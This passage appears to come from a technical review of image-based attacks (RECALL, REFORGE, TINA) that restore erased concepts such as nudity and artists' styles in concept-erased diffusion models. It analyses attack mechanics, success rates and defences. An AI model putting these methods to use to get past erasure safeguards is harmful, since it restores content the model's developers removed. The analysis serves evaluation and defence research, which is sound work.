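The rules for counting a success also differ between concepts. For churches and parachutes, the object had to be the classifier's top answer. This can miss real successes, especially for churches, because the classifier also has categories for monasteries and bell towers. For Van Gogh, the painter only had to appear among the top ten answers. This rule is much more lenient and probably contributes to the high scores in every text condition.

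*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), another evaluation, gives mixed evidence. It tested six erasure methods with 20 pairs of prompts and ten noise seeds for each concept. After erasure with MACE, the model still drew Van Gogh's style in 66 per cent of cases, close to the 72 per cent that Liu and colleagues found for plain prompts. But in at least 80 of 200 cases, the original model drew the style and the model erased with UCE didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the 98 per cent that Liu and colleagues recorded for UCE. The two evaluations used different prompts and possibly different copies of the erased model, so the lenient rule may explain only part of the difference.

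The main table also has no row for the original model. If the classifier recognizes only some of the churches that an unerased generator draws, then the ceiling is below 100 per cent, and Receler's 20 per cent should be compared with that lower figure. Komaei Koma and colleagues include such a row, and their detector found nudity in about 85 per cent of the original model's pictures. They also used separate classifiers for training and evaluation, and had people check 2,000 pictures per method. The human results were close to the automatic ones. For RECALL, it would be enough to use one classifier to determine when to stop and a different one, or a person, to judge whether the final picture counts.

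### No test optimizes both inputs

No condition in the main experiment optimizes the picture and the text together, so the results can't show whether joint optimization would do better than RECALL. They do suggest a baseline for a joint attack, since an attacker could run both existing attacks and keep whichever one works. Against RECE on churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded with 26 of the 50 prompts and RECALL with 23. Running both would therefore succeed with between 26 prompts, if RECALL's successes are all among UnlearnDiffAtk's, and 49, if the two sets don't overlap. Publishing the results prompt by prompt would show where in that range the total falls, without any new experiments. To improve on it, a joint search would need to succeed on prompts where both separate attacks had failed, with no more tries than the two had between them.

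## Does the attack carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect, and to newer generators?

RECALL computes its gradients from the erased model, so it can't attack a hosted service that keeps its weights private. Zou and colleagues designed REFORGE, released in March 2026, for that situation. The attacker does all the optimization on a public model that stands in for the hidden one.

### Building the picture on a stand-in

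Like RECALL, REFORGE leaves the prompt unchanged and needs a reference image of the erased concept. It first simplifies the reference into broad, flat strokes of colour, which keeps the composition but loses the detail. A parachute, for example, becomes a coloured dome on a plain background.

The stand-in's image encoder then converts the simplified picture and the reference to latents, z_adv and z_ref. The attack changes the simplified picture to reduce

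L = ‖z_ref − z_adv‖² / n

where n is the number of values in the latent. RECALL compares a denoiser's responses to two latents, whereas REFORGE compares the latents directly. Neither the erased model nor any denoiser appears in the loss.

The stand-in's denoiser does help to decide where the picture changes. REFORGE combines its cross-attention maps, which link words to parts of the picture, into a mask M and scales it so that its largest value is 1. Each step changes the picture x by

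x ← x − η · (∇L ⊙ M)

where η is the step size. With a parachute prompt, M should be high around the canopy, so the canopy changes fastest. The prompt influences the picture only through this mask.

Suppose the encoder simply returned the pixels, and each step closed 5 per cent of the gap between the picture and the reference where M = 1. After 50 steps, a pixel with M = 1 would have about 8 per cent of its original gap left (0.95⁵⁰), and a pixel with M = 0.1 would have about 78 per cent left (0.995⁵⁰). The canopy would be nearly finished, but the sky would still look painted. With enough steps the sky would also get close to the reference, because a small M only slows changes, and they stop only where M is exactly zero.

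The best denoising stage for reading the attention depended on the concept. It was an early, noisy stage for parachutes, a middle stage for Van Gogh and a late one for nudity. The early stage makes some sense for parachutes, since a canopy is a large shape and large shapes form first.

### Why a public stand-in can work

Attacks built on one image classifier often lose strength against another, because the two networks respond differently to small changes. REFORGE avoids much of this problem when the target is an erased version of the stand-in. None of the erasure methods described earlier changes the image encoder, so for any picture x,

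E_erased(x) = E_public(x)

where E is the image encoder. The attacker can work out exactly which latent the hidden model will compute from the picture, and the loss L is the same on both models. Only the response of the erased model's remaining parts is unknown. This explanation is an inference from how the methods work, and Zou and colleagues don't test it.

If this is right, REFORGE produces the same adversarial image regardless of the target's erasure method, given the same reference and prompt. Because the attack doesn't adapt to the target model, differences in success between erased models then come from the models and from chance.

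The experiments tested a fairly easy kind of black-box attack, because the stand-in and all the targets were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A service with a different image encoder would turn the same picture into a different latent, so the equation above would no longer hold. The attack might still work, because a canopy that is visible in the picture is there whichever encoder processes it. Zou and colleagues describe REFORGE as applicable to closed services, but they didn't test it on one.

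### Results on six erased models

The target models had concepts erased with ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn, DoCo, MACE or ConceptPrune. Zou and colleagues compared REFORGE with the plain prompt and with three text attacks that don't need the target's weights: Ring-A-Bell, the altered prompts from MMA-Diffusion, and SneakyPrompt, which searches for prompts by reinforcement learning. Each method could use at most ten generations from the erased model. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

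| Erased concept | Plain prompt | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 47.66 | 32.88 | 48.88 | 58.55 | 66.55 |
| Parachute | 29.25 | 17.40 | 39.25 | 38.51 | 70.36 |
| Van Gogh | 71.17 | 35.76 | 70.17 | 62.49 | 74.99 |

REFORGE had a large lead only on parachutes, where it beat the best text attack by 31 points. On Van Gogh, it beat the plain prompt by less than four points (216 successes to 205, each in 288 attempts), and no text attack beat the plain prompt. Five of the six models still produced the style for more than half of the plain prompts, so there was little erasure for an attack to overcome.

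SneakyPrompt did worse than the plain prompt on every concept. Ten generations are probably too few for a method that learns from the target's responses, so its figures are weak evidence about text attacks in general.

The separate results for each model change the picture for nudity.

| Erasure method | Nudity, plain prompt | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, REFORGE | Parachute, plain prompt | Parachute, MMA-Diffusion | Parachute, REFORGE |
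|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.00 | 78.66 | 65.33 | 15.55 | 44.44 | 93.33 |
| UCE | 54.66 | 65.33 | 69.33 | 6.66 | 13.33 | 71.11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.66 | 2.33 | 62.66 | 4.44 | 6.66 | 57.77 |
| DoCo | 76.00 | 93.33 | 89.33 | 46.66 | 64.44 | 91.11 |
| MACE | 24.00 | 11.33 | 14.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 | 11.11 |
| ConceptPrune | 94.66 | 100.00 | 98.00 | 95.55 | 100.00 | 97.77 |

REFORGE leads on nudity only because of its results against AdvUnlearn. Across the other five models, Ring-A-Bell had an average attack success rate of 69.7 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for REFORGE. RECALL exposed the same weakness in AdvUnlearn, whose defence is in the text encoder. On parachutes, REFORGE still leads MMA-Diffusion's prompts by 27 percentage points when AdvUnlearn is excluded.

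REFORGE was also much faster, taking about 35 seconds per example on a single consumer graphics card, compared with roughly 290 for SneakyPrompt, 320 for Ring-A-Bell and 1,000 for MMA-Diffusion. Zou and colleagues attribute the speed to the simplified starting picture and the mask. A simpler explanation may be that the gradient only has to pass through the image encoder.

### Would an ordinary picture do as well?

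The main comparison doesn't include the plain prompt with an unoptimized picture, so it can't show what the optimization contributes. This matters more for REFORGE than for RECALL, because REFORGE can lower its loss only by moving the picture's latent closer to the reference's. The picture starts as a simplified copy of the reference, and the optimization moves it part of the way back.

No control tests the simplified copy without gradient steps. Image-to-image generation can turn rough strokes into realistic pictures, so a coloured dome and the word "parachute" might be enough to make some of these models produce a parachute.

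The RECALL experiments offer a rough comparison. On models erased with the same six methods, Liu and colleagues paired parachute prompts with one unaltered picture of a parachute and succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average, almost exactly REFORGE's rate. Without MACE, the unaltered picture averaged 71 per cent and REFORGE 82. The prompts and reference images differed, and the amount of noise added to the input image may have differed too. The comparison therefore can't replace a proper control, but it does show that a 70 per cent success rate on parachutes is possible without optimization.

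For nudity, using an ordinary picture seems less likely to explain the attack's success. Against AdvUnlearn, the unaltered picture and prompt succeeded 7 per cent of the time in the RECALL experiments, compared with 63 per cent for REFORGE. But the references were more helpful in the REFORGE experiments. Zou and colleagues used another generator to make a reference picture from each prompt, and they dropped prompts whose reference didn't show the concept. REFORGE therefore started with a picture of the scene it was trying to produce. An attacker who had such a picture would not need the attack, but this is still a reasonable way to test a model.

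REFORGE doesn't depend entirely on this close match. Its success rate remained high when Zou and colleagues instead used four randomly chosen references for each task.

Another hint comes from their comparison of loss functions, in which mean squared error worked better than the L2 distance on every concept. They attribute this to more stable optimization. But if d is the difference between the two latents, the gradient of ‖d‖²/n with respect to the latent is 2d/n, and the gradient of ‖d‖ is d/‖d‖. Both point in the same direction, and so do the resulting changes to the picture. The two losses differ only in how far each step goes, so the difference in success must come from how far the picture moved. It would be useful to know what happens when it moves all the way to the reference.

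The paper doesn't isolate the mask's effect either. It compares masks from different layers and denoising stages with each other, but not with a uniform mask over the whole image. The best-performing choice of layers came from a preliminary analysis, and if that analysis used the same prompts, their advantage is probably slightly inflated.

It is also unclear whether REFORGE used the full ten-generation budget, or whether the plain prompt got ten tries as well. The printed algorithm generates a single picture with the erased model, and the experiments used a fixed random seed.

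### The failures on MACE

REFORGE did badly against MACE. On nudity, it succeeded with 22 of 150 prompts, while the plain prompts succeeded with 36, so adding the input image made the attack less effective. On parachutes, it succeeded with 5 of 45, compared with 3 for the plain prompts and 8 for Ring-A-Bell. The images generated with REFORGE also matched their prompts less well than those generated from the plain prompts, with CLIP scores of 17.95 versus 19.34 for nudity and 20.45 versus 22.19 for parachutes.

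This isn't strong evidence that MACE resists input images. RECALL recovered parachutes from a MACE model with all 50 of its prompts, and the unaltered pair did so with 36. RECALL adapts the picture to the erased denoiser, which REFORGE can't do. That may explain why RECALL did better than REFORGE, but it wouldn't explain the success of the unaltered pair, which isn't adapted to any model.

The two teams may have used different copies of the MACE model, or added different amounts of noise to the input image. More noise would help the defence, because less of the canopy would remain visible. Running both attacks on one copy of the model, with the same references and amount of noise, would show whether access to the weights made the difference.

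### RECALL on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

All the results so far are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Liu and colleagues also ran RECALL on versions 2.0 and 2.1 after erasing the same four concepts with UCE. These are the success rates in per cent, with UCE on version 1.4 for comparison.

| Version | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76.76 | 100.00 | 68.00 | 96.00 |
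| 2.0 | 70.42 | 100.00 | 92.00 | 96.00 |
| 2.1 | 68.31 | 100.00 | 94.00 | 98.00 |

The attack works on more than one version of the generator. However, RECALL optimized its images on each erased model, so its results don't show whether an image made for version 1.4 would work on 2.1. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would be a simple test of transfer.

The table has no rates for plain prompts or unaltered pictures on the newer versions. Without them, the 100 per cent for Van Gogh is almost meaningless, since UCE had barely removed the style from version 1.4. The rise for churches, from 68 to more than 90 per cent, could mean that the attack works better on the newer models or that UCE erases churches less thoroughly from them. UCE is only one of the ten methods tested on version 1.4, and it doesn't use adversarial training, so the stronger defences remain untested on 2.0 and 2.1.

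### Flow-matching transformers

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same basic design as 1.4. FLUX, a more recent family of generators from Black Forest Labs, differs in ways that could affect the attack. It is a flow-matching model, so it mixes the latent z with noise ε along a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

A rectified-flow model learns to predict the velocity ε − z instead of the noise. Image-to-image generation can still start partway along the line between the picture and the noise, and at t = 0.5 the two have equal weight. In principle, RECALL could match two velocity predictions instead of two noise predictions, and REFORGE's loss would need only a new image encoder.

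FLUX also replaces the U-Net with a transformer that has no separate cross-attention layers. It joins the text and picture into one sequence, where every element can attend to every other in the same operation.

This removes a limit on what the attacker's picture can do. Attention no longer mixes only the prompt's values but includes the picture's too, so a canopy in the input image can contribute directly to the output. The words can also attend to the picture, so the picture can change how the model processes the prompt.

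Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that prompt attacks designed for Stable Diffusion do poorly on erased FLUX models. They give two main reasons:

- FLUX uses a text encoder named T5, whose vectors depend heavily on the whole sentence. When Jiang and colleagues computed the direction that Ring-A-Bell uses to represent nudity, the nearest words in the encoder used by Stable Diffusion were related to it, but the nearest in T5 included "matter" and "leader".
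- T5's output for a prompt can contain nearly 18 times as many numbers, and optimizing one prompt on FLUX can take more than 20 minutes.

An input image doesn't pass through the text encoder, so neither obstacle applies to it. The failure of text attacks on FLUX is therefore only weak evidence that paired image and text inputs would fail too.

There is some reason to expect a picture to work well. According to Jiang and colleagues, the existing erasure methods for FLUX all reduce the attention paid to the words that name the concept. If the picture contains a parachute but the prompt asks only for "a clear sky over a valley", the prompt has no word for the parachute to suppress, and the parachute could survive through attention within the picture. This is only a hypothesis, because the same edits might also change how the model handles other prompts.

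ReFlux, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, doesn't test this hypothesis because the attacker has to alter the model and not just its inputs. It restores the concept by training a small add-on to the model's text parameters.

Other recent evaluations also concentrate on text. *EraseAnything++* (2026), an erasure method for flow-matching transformers, reports tests with the ReFlux dataset, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. *GRACE* (2026) covers Stable Diffusion 2.1, the larger SDXL and FLUX.1, and tests robustness with Ring-A-Bell and a search over text vectors. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which is about removing visual knowledge, still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six of its seven attacks change the prompt or its vectors, and the seventh, TINA+, recovers a starting latent without using text. None of the attacks pairs an input image with a prompt.

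Two searches of the preprint literature found no test of paired inputs on a concept-erased flow-matching or transformer generator. It is therefore an open question whether the results for Stable Diffusion extend to these models.

A useful test would need a FLUX model from which the concept had actually been removed. *FlowErase-RL* compares erasure methods on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model. The success rate for producing the erased objects was still 54.78 per cent after erasure with ESD, and 78.98 per cent with EraseAnything, a method adapted to FLUX. DVE, which corrects the model's predictions during generation, reduced that rate to 3.82 per cent, but the rate for objects it was supposed to keep was only 19.43 per cent. With FlowErase-RL, the rates were 0.77 per cent for erased objects and 98.1 per cent for kept ones.

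That makes FlowErase-RL the most informative target of the four. A paired attack on the ESD version could succeed half the time without defeating any erasure. FlowErase-RL also trains the model by rewarding images it generates from prompts, so an attacker's input image would put the model outside its training conditions, much as with ESD on Stable Diffusion.

### Models built for editing

Image editors are an obvious target for a paired attack because every request already includes a picture and an instruction. Many also use the input picture throughout generation, not just as a starting point. The searches found no paired attack designed to restore an erased concept in such an editor. The editing test in *Concept Corrector* comes closest, but it used pictures optimized to evade an output checker.

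Testing an editor would also require a different definition of success. If a user uploads a photograph of a church and asks for a brighter sky, a good editor should keep the church. A detector would find a church in the output even if the model could no longer draw one. A fairer test would start with a picture that has no church, or ask for one in an empty part of the scene, and count only churches the model added. An attack could still hide traces of a church in the input, so the same detector would have to check the uploaded picture first.

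## Does success show that the concept was still in the model?

Liu and colleagues think it does. They write that RECALL "recovers the original concept distribution" and doesn't simply transform the reference image. On this view, the model still had the concept of a parachute after erasure, and the attack made it accessible again. The objection is that the attacker gave the model a picture of a parachute. A model with no concept of parachutes might still copy the shape, much as people can trace a word in an alphabet they can't read.

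Both accounts could be partly right, and how much each explains could differ between a parachute canopy and Van Gogh's brushwork. RECALL's loss can't distinguish between the two accounts, because copying the reference brings the loss to zero on any model.

### Swapping the reference image

Liu and colleagues replaced their usual reference image, which another generator had made, with three pictures from the internet. Success stayed between 92 and 96 per cent on the church-erased ESD model and ranged from 66 to 72 per cent on the UCE model. It varied more for nudity on ESD, from 72 to 87 per cent.

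The attack therefore doesn't depend on one particular picture. But every replacement for the church task showed a church, so copying should work about equally well with any of them. The poor results with unrelated references also fit both explanations, since the attack would need a relevant reference either to copy from or to guide the model.

References that show only part of the concept are more informative, because the model has to add the rest. For nudity, Liu and colleagues tried pictures of a man and a woman in swimwear. Both worked better than unrelated pictures, and the man's picture tended to work better than the woman's. But the detector counts a bare male chest as nudity, so the man's picture already contained what the attack was supposed to recover. The woman's picture is a fairer test, and its result is some evidence that the model contributed something. A similar test for parachutes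 could use an open umbrella or a hot-air balloon.

### Do varied pictures rule out copying?

The first version of the paper also compares how varied the results are, using the Inception Score and LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look to a neural network. Higher values mean more variety.

| Input | Nudity, LPIPS | Nudity, Inception Score | Church, LPIPS | Church, Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
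| Reference image alone | 0.20 | 3.30 | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Prompt alone | 0.46 | 4.77 | 0.44 | 3.24 |
| RECALL's image and the prompt | 0.42 | 4.36 | 0.37 | 2.72 |

RECALL's pictures are nearly as varied as those from text alone, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the attack draws on the model's own knowledge. This variety rules out near-duplicates of the reference, but the model could still be copying the concept from it, because these measures compare whole pictures. A model could copy the same church tower from the reference every time, generate a different scene around it for each prompt, and still score well. Comparing only the parts of the pictures that contain the church would be a better test.

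The image-only condition is also a weak comparison, since it uses the same picture every time and has no prompt to vary the scene. The ICLR version adds a comparison that pairs the unaltered reference image with a prompt, and RECALL's results are more varied than those as well. But RECALL starts from an image that is mostly random noise. When Liu and colleagues removed that noise, LPIPS on nudity fell from 0.42 to 0.23, close to the image-only figure. Most of the variety therefore seems to come from the noise, which would add variety whether or not the concept was still in the model.

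If the text-only Inception Score of 3.24 comes from the plain church prompts used in the main experiment, it must include pictures without churches. Those prompts produced a church from the UCE model only 3 times in 50, and the Inception Score of a set of pictures can't exceed the number of pictures in it. The score would then measure the variety of whatever the erased model draws when asked for a church. To support a claim about the original concept distribution, the comparison should use churches drawn by the original model.

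The nudity figures may also mix two models. The paper says the comparison used UCE, but another table lists RECALL's Inception Score as 3.30 on UCE and 4.36 on ESD. If 3.30 is correct, RECALL has no advantage over the image-only condition in Inception Score.

### How much of the reference ends up in the input?

The strongest evidence for copying is that the unaltered parachute reference, used alone with no prompt or optimization, produced a detectable parachute 83.20 per cent of the time. The parachute itself can probably carry over into the results, since Liu and colleagues concede that the reference's background can.

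RECALL's mixing step adds more of the reference as the attack runs. Under the weighted average in the text of the ICLR version, each mix keeps 95 per cent of the current latent and takes the other 5 per cent from the reference. If nothing else changed it, the latent after n mixes would be

0.95ⁿ · z_start + (1 − 0.95ⁿ) · z_ref

A full run has 50 steps and mixes in the reference every fifth step, so at most ten times. After ten mixes, the reference would make up about 40 per cent of the latent, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

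That leaves out the reference's 25 per cent share of the starting picture. The image encoder preserves this share only roughly, because it isn't linear. If it preserved the share exactly, the random part would have a weight of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 after ten mixes, leaving 0.55 for the reference.

The paper's algorithm adds 5 per cent of the reference without shrinking the current latent. Ten of these steps add half a copy of the reference to the quarter already there. The random part keeps its original weight of 0.75, so the two parts end up equal. The two rules give similar shares for the reference:

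| Number of mixes | Formula in the text | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 35% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% |

Most successful attacks stop early, so the row for three mixes is probably more typical than the row for ten. The gradient steps also change the latent and could move it towards or away from the reference. Under either rule, the attacker still submits a picture that contains a substantial amount of the reference.

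A larger share of the reference doesn't always make the attack more successful. On the church-erased ESD model, RECALL without mixing succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the complete reference with the same prompts. If the attack simply copied the reference, the complete reference should have done better, although RECALL's repeated checks may account for some of the difference. Copying also explains the Van Gogh results poorly. The reference alone never produced a detectable Van Gogh, so much of the style in the successful attacks probably came from the prompt and what the model had retained.

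Liu and colleagues also varied the mixing weight. Success was highest at small to moderate weights, and larger weights lowered it while making the pictures slightly more varied. Whether the added variety is evidence against copying depends on which mixing rule the program used. If it took weighted averages, more of the reference should make the pictures more alike, since ten averages at a weight of 0.4 would leave an almost perfect copy of it. Ten additions at that weight would instead add four whole copies, giving a latent far larger than any the decoder normally receives, and the resulting pictures could easily be both varied and bad.

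### Would the attack work on a model that never saw a parachute?

Neither version of the RECALL paper reports running the same attack on a control model trained without the concept. For parachutes, researchers would remove every image of a parachute from the training data, train a generator of the same design, and run RECALL on it with the same prompts, reference images, amount of noise and number of checks.

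If RECALL succeeded as often on this model as on the erased ones, its success would not be evidence of leftover knowledge, because the reference and general skills such as drawing fabric and rounded shapes would be enough to explain it. If it almost always failed on this model, its success on erased models would have to depend on something left from their original training.

An intermediate success rate would provide a baseline. Suppose RECALL succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the model that had never seen parachutes, compared with its average of 97 per cent on the erased models. Leftover knowledge could then explain the 37-point difference, but it wouldn't be needed to explain the other 60 points.

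If attacks succeeded equally often on the erased model and on a control never trained on parachutes, that could show that success is weak evidence that the concept remains, but it wouldn't prove that erasure had removed it. ESD trains a model to steer its outputs away from parachutes, and the control has had no such training. An erased model could therefore retain the concept and still score lower than the control.

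Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of compute, although a small one might be enough. It would take less compute to invent an object that appears in no training set, use a drawing of it as the reference, and attack an ordinary, unerased model. The model would have no memory of the object, so the success rate would measure how often the attack can produce it from the picture alone. People would have to judge the results, since no existing classifier would recognize the object.

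### Tests that supply less of the concept

Lu and colleagues (2025) tested erased models in several ways to see whether erasure destroys a model's ability to draw a concept or only steers the model away from it. The tests differ in how much information about the concept they give the model.

The test that gives the model the least help adds extra random noise after each denoising step. The model receives an ordinary prompt and no picture, but the noise can push it off the denoising path it learned during erasure. Another test has the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model run the rest. The erased model therefore starts from a partly formed parachute, and the researchers can vary how complete it is.

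The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased object, averaged over ten objects that include parachutes and churches. The last column gives the percentage for objects that the model was supposed to keep. The task vector method trains a model on the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model against them. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training, making the model worse at denoising pictures of the concept.

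| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise | Original's first 5 steps | Original's first 10 steps | Objects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
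| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The extra-noise results are good evidence that many of these objects were still represented in the ESD and UCE models. Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept, which inflates the success rates. The selection matters less for this question, because if the classifier correctly finds a parachute in the chosen picture, the model generated that parachute.

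They also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased model some chance of producing the concept. But the proof assumes that part of the concept survived the erasure, so only the experiments provide evidence about whether it did.

The unfinished pictures are relevant to the copying account because they show that an erased model doesn't automatically finish whatever it receives. When the original model did the first 10 of the 50 steps and a model erased with gradient ascent did the rest, the erased object appeared only 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent when the original model did all 50. However, a model erased this way isn't a perfect substitute for one that never saw the object, because gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on pictures of that object and also damages its drawing of other objects.

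Their inpainting test has a problem similar to RECALL's. The researchers covered a square in the middle of a picture, about a fifth of its area, and had each model fill it in. The classifier examined the whole picture, most of which still showed the object. It found the object 62 to 69 per cent of the time for every erased model, so the figures hardly distinguish between the models. CLIP scores for the filled square alone are more useful, ranging from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model.

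Text attacks are also stronger evidence of leftover knowledge than RECALL, because they supply much less information. UnlearnDiffAtk adds up to five tokens to a prompt, and choosing five from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys only about 78 bits. A Stable Diffusion latent contains 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, enough to describe one parachute canopy in detail. The extra tokens might still describe a parachute indirectly, as a dome of fabric with cords, but most of the visual detail would have to come from the model.

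### Does TINA avoid the objection?

*TINA* (March 2026) argues that erased models keep their visual knowledge, and tests this without text. The attack takes a picture of the erased concept made by the original model, then looks for a starting latent from which the erased model will regenerate that picture with an empty prompt.

It does this by running a deterministic version of denoising in reverse. Neighbouring latents on the path must satisfy

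z_t = a_t · z_(t−1) + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

where ∅ is the empty prompt and the noise schedule fixes a_t and b_t. The difficulty is that the unknown z_t appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to estimate the noise from z_(t−1) instead, but the errors build up over many steps. TINA uses the shortcut only as a first guess, then adjusts z_t by gradient descent until the two sides nearly agree.

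The attack recovered tench, a kind of fish, from five erased models in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. One of those models used STEREO, and three text-based attacks succeeded against it at most 2 per cent of the time. The attack recovered Van Gogh's style 70 to 80 per cent of the time on seven models and 44 per cent of the time on an eighth, which used STEREO.

The copying objection also applies to these results. If anything, it applies more strongly to TINA than to RECALL, because the latent TINA finds encodes one complete picture. The denoising step is the same equation solved for z_(t−1), so if the equation holds at every step, denoising returns the original picture exactly, whatever the network ε_θ has learned.

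A denoiser that always predicts zero noise contains no information about images, but it can still return a perfect parachute. With this denoiser, the equation becomes z_t = a_t · z_(t−1), so the reverse process only shrinks the latent. If the latent shrinks to a tenth of its size over the whole run, the forward process multiplies it by ten and recovers the parachute exactly. The empty prompt rules out text as the source of the concept, but the starting latent could still be the source.

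Some of TINA's results fit this explanation. On one ESD model, success rose from 46 to 70 per cent when the attack put more effort into making the two sides agree, as would be expected if success depended on accurate copying. The success rates for tench also fit, because they were similar across five quite different erasure methods. They were also close to 78 per cent, the rate at which the classifier in Lu and colleagues' tests recognized objects drawn by the original model. Those tests used different objects and prompts, but TINA may have been reproducing nearly every picture that the classifier could recognize.

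The failures on STEREO are harder to explain by copying alone. The regenerated pictures kept the composition of the originals but lost Van Gogh's brushwork and colours. The researchers suggest that STEREO had disrupted the model's knowledge of the style. Alternatively, the search may have been less accurate on that model and lost fine texture first.

The paper's remaining evidence comes from an ESD model's responses to starting latents for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. A plot of the latents showed little separation between the four groups, but a plot of the network's internal activity showed clear clusters. The paper concludes that the latents activate knowledge of each concept. But each latent determines a particular picture, so the information that distinguishes the groups must already be in the latents, even if the plot doesn't show it. A network never trained on parachutes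 might also separate the groups, and the paper doesn't test one.

The paper came close to a useful control. The researchers also attacked PixArt, a transformer-based generator, and first considered using tench again. PixArt couldn't draw a tench, so they erased parachutes instead and showed that TINA could make the model draw them again. Running TINA on the unedited PixArt with a picture of a tench would have been more revealing. If the fish had appeared, TINA's success on erased models would be weak evidence that the concept was still in them.

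### When the source matters

For someone trying to prevent harmful pictures, the source of the concept matters little, because a violent image is just as violent if the model copied part of it from an upload. The more important question is whether the attack gives users something they didn't already have. Placing the uploaded picture's content in fifty new scenes gives them much more than returning a slightly altered copy. RECALL's diversity results are more useful for this question than for showing what the model retained.

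The source does matter when a developer claims that a model has forgotten something. Suppose an artist asks a company to remove their style, and someone later gets the style back by uploading one of the artist's paintings. This may show that the service can still imitate the artist, but not that the company failed to remove the style from the weights. Getting the style from an ordinary prompt and extra noise would be much stronger evidence that it was still there.

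## Which defences work against paired inputs?

A company that hosts a generator can inspect every upload, intervene during denoising and check the finished picture, but a developer who publishes weights has to rely on the weights themselves. Researchers have tested few defences against an optimized picture, and none has reliably stopped one. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) compared nine erasure methods, and the RECALL attack still succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the best of them.

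### Checking or limiting the upload

The simplest defence is to refuse input images, which stops every paired attack but also removes image editing from the service. A milder rule would set a minimum amount of noise for image-to-image generation. If the input image never makes up more than 1 per cent of the starting mixture's variance, little of an attacker's picture of a parachute will survive, but the noise will also obscure most of an ordinary user's photograph.

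A service can also check the picture and the prompt together. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) proposes this for image editors, to stop attacks that put the harmful instruction in the picture. Two recent open editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit, use a vision-language model to encode the user's picture and text. The defence uses that model to check whether the edited image would be safe. It reuses the stored results of the first encoding, so the check adds very little time.

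Prompt filters check only the text, so they miss a parachute in the picture when the prompt mentions only a valley. Joint inspection avoids this problem because the inspecting model receives both the picture and the prompt. But the model has to predict what the generator will do with the pair. That is fairly easy when the picture contains a readable instruction, and may be much harder for RECALL's pictures, which start as mostly random noise. Running pictures from RECALL and REFORGE through such a model would be a simple first test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no built-in vision-language model, so a service using this generator would have to add one.

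### Erasure methods tested against RECALL

The November 2026 comparison covered nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects, including churches and parachutes. The researchers attacked each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 80 prompts per concept. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. It also gives the CLIP score on 200 everyday captions, which measures ordinary image quality. The original model's CLIP score was 25.75.

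| Erasure method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | CLIP score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 3.2 | 26.6 | 45.0 | 24.57 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 24.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.5 | 25.7 | 62.1 | 25.25 |
| RECE | 8.0 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 24.34 |
| SalUn | 13.3 | 55.6 | 71.0 | 25.50 |
| ConceptPrune | 11.8 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 25.56 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 58.1 | 85.6 | 24.99 |
| UCE | 31.3 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 25.65 |
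| AEGIS | 25.2 | 72.5 | 96.7 | 24.40 |

The three methods that best resisted the text attack also best resisted RECALL, so hardening a model against text seems to protect somewhat against images, or at least to correlate with such protection. AdvUnlearn again has the largest gap between the two attacks, at 36 points.

AEGIS did worst, although Li and colleagues designed it for robustness and reported that UnlearnDiffAtk very rarely succeeded against it on nudity. In this comparison, plain prompts alone brought the concept back a quarter of the time. The concept may have been poorly erased from the tested copies, in which case the 96.7 per cent result is weak evidence about the method.

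CeFlune, the paper's own method, first finds the denoiser layers that react to the concept. It records each linear layer's activity throughout generation, once with a prompt such as "parachute" and once with no text, and selects the layers whose two records aren't significantly correlated. For parachutes it selected six layers, which contain about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. It then trains only those layers, using an ESD-like target and a penalty that pulls their response to "parachute" towards the original model's response to no text. The noisy latents for training come from ordinary photographs unrelated to the concept.

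CeFlune leads STEREO by 25 successes in 480 attempts, which could be chance. CeFlune also lowered the parachute-erased model's CLIP score on everyday captions to 19.58, while the other five models averaged 25.57, close to the original. Part of CeFlune's resistance on parachutes may therefore come from general damage to the model.

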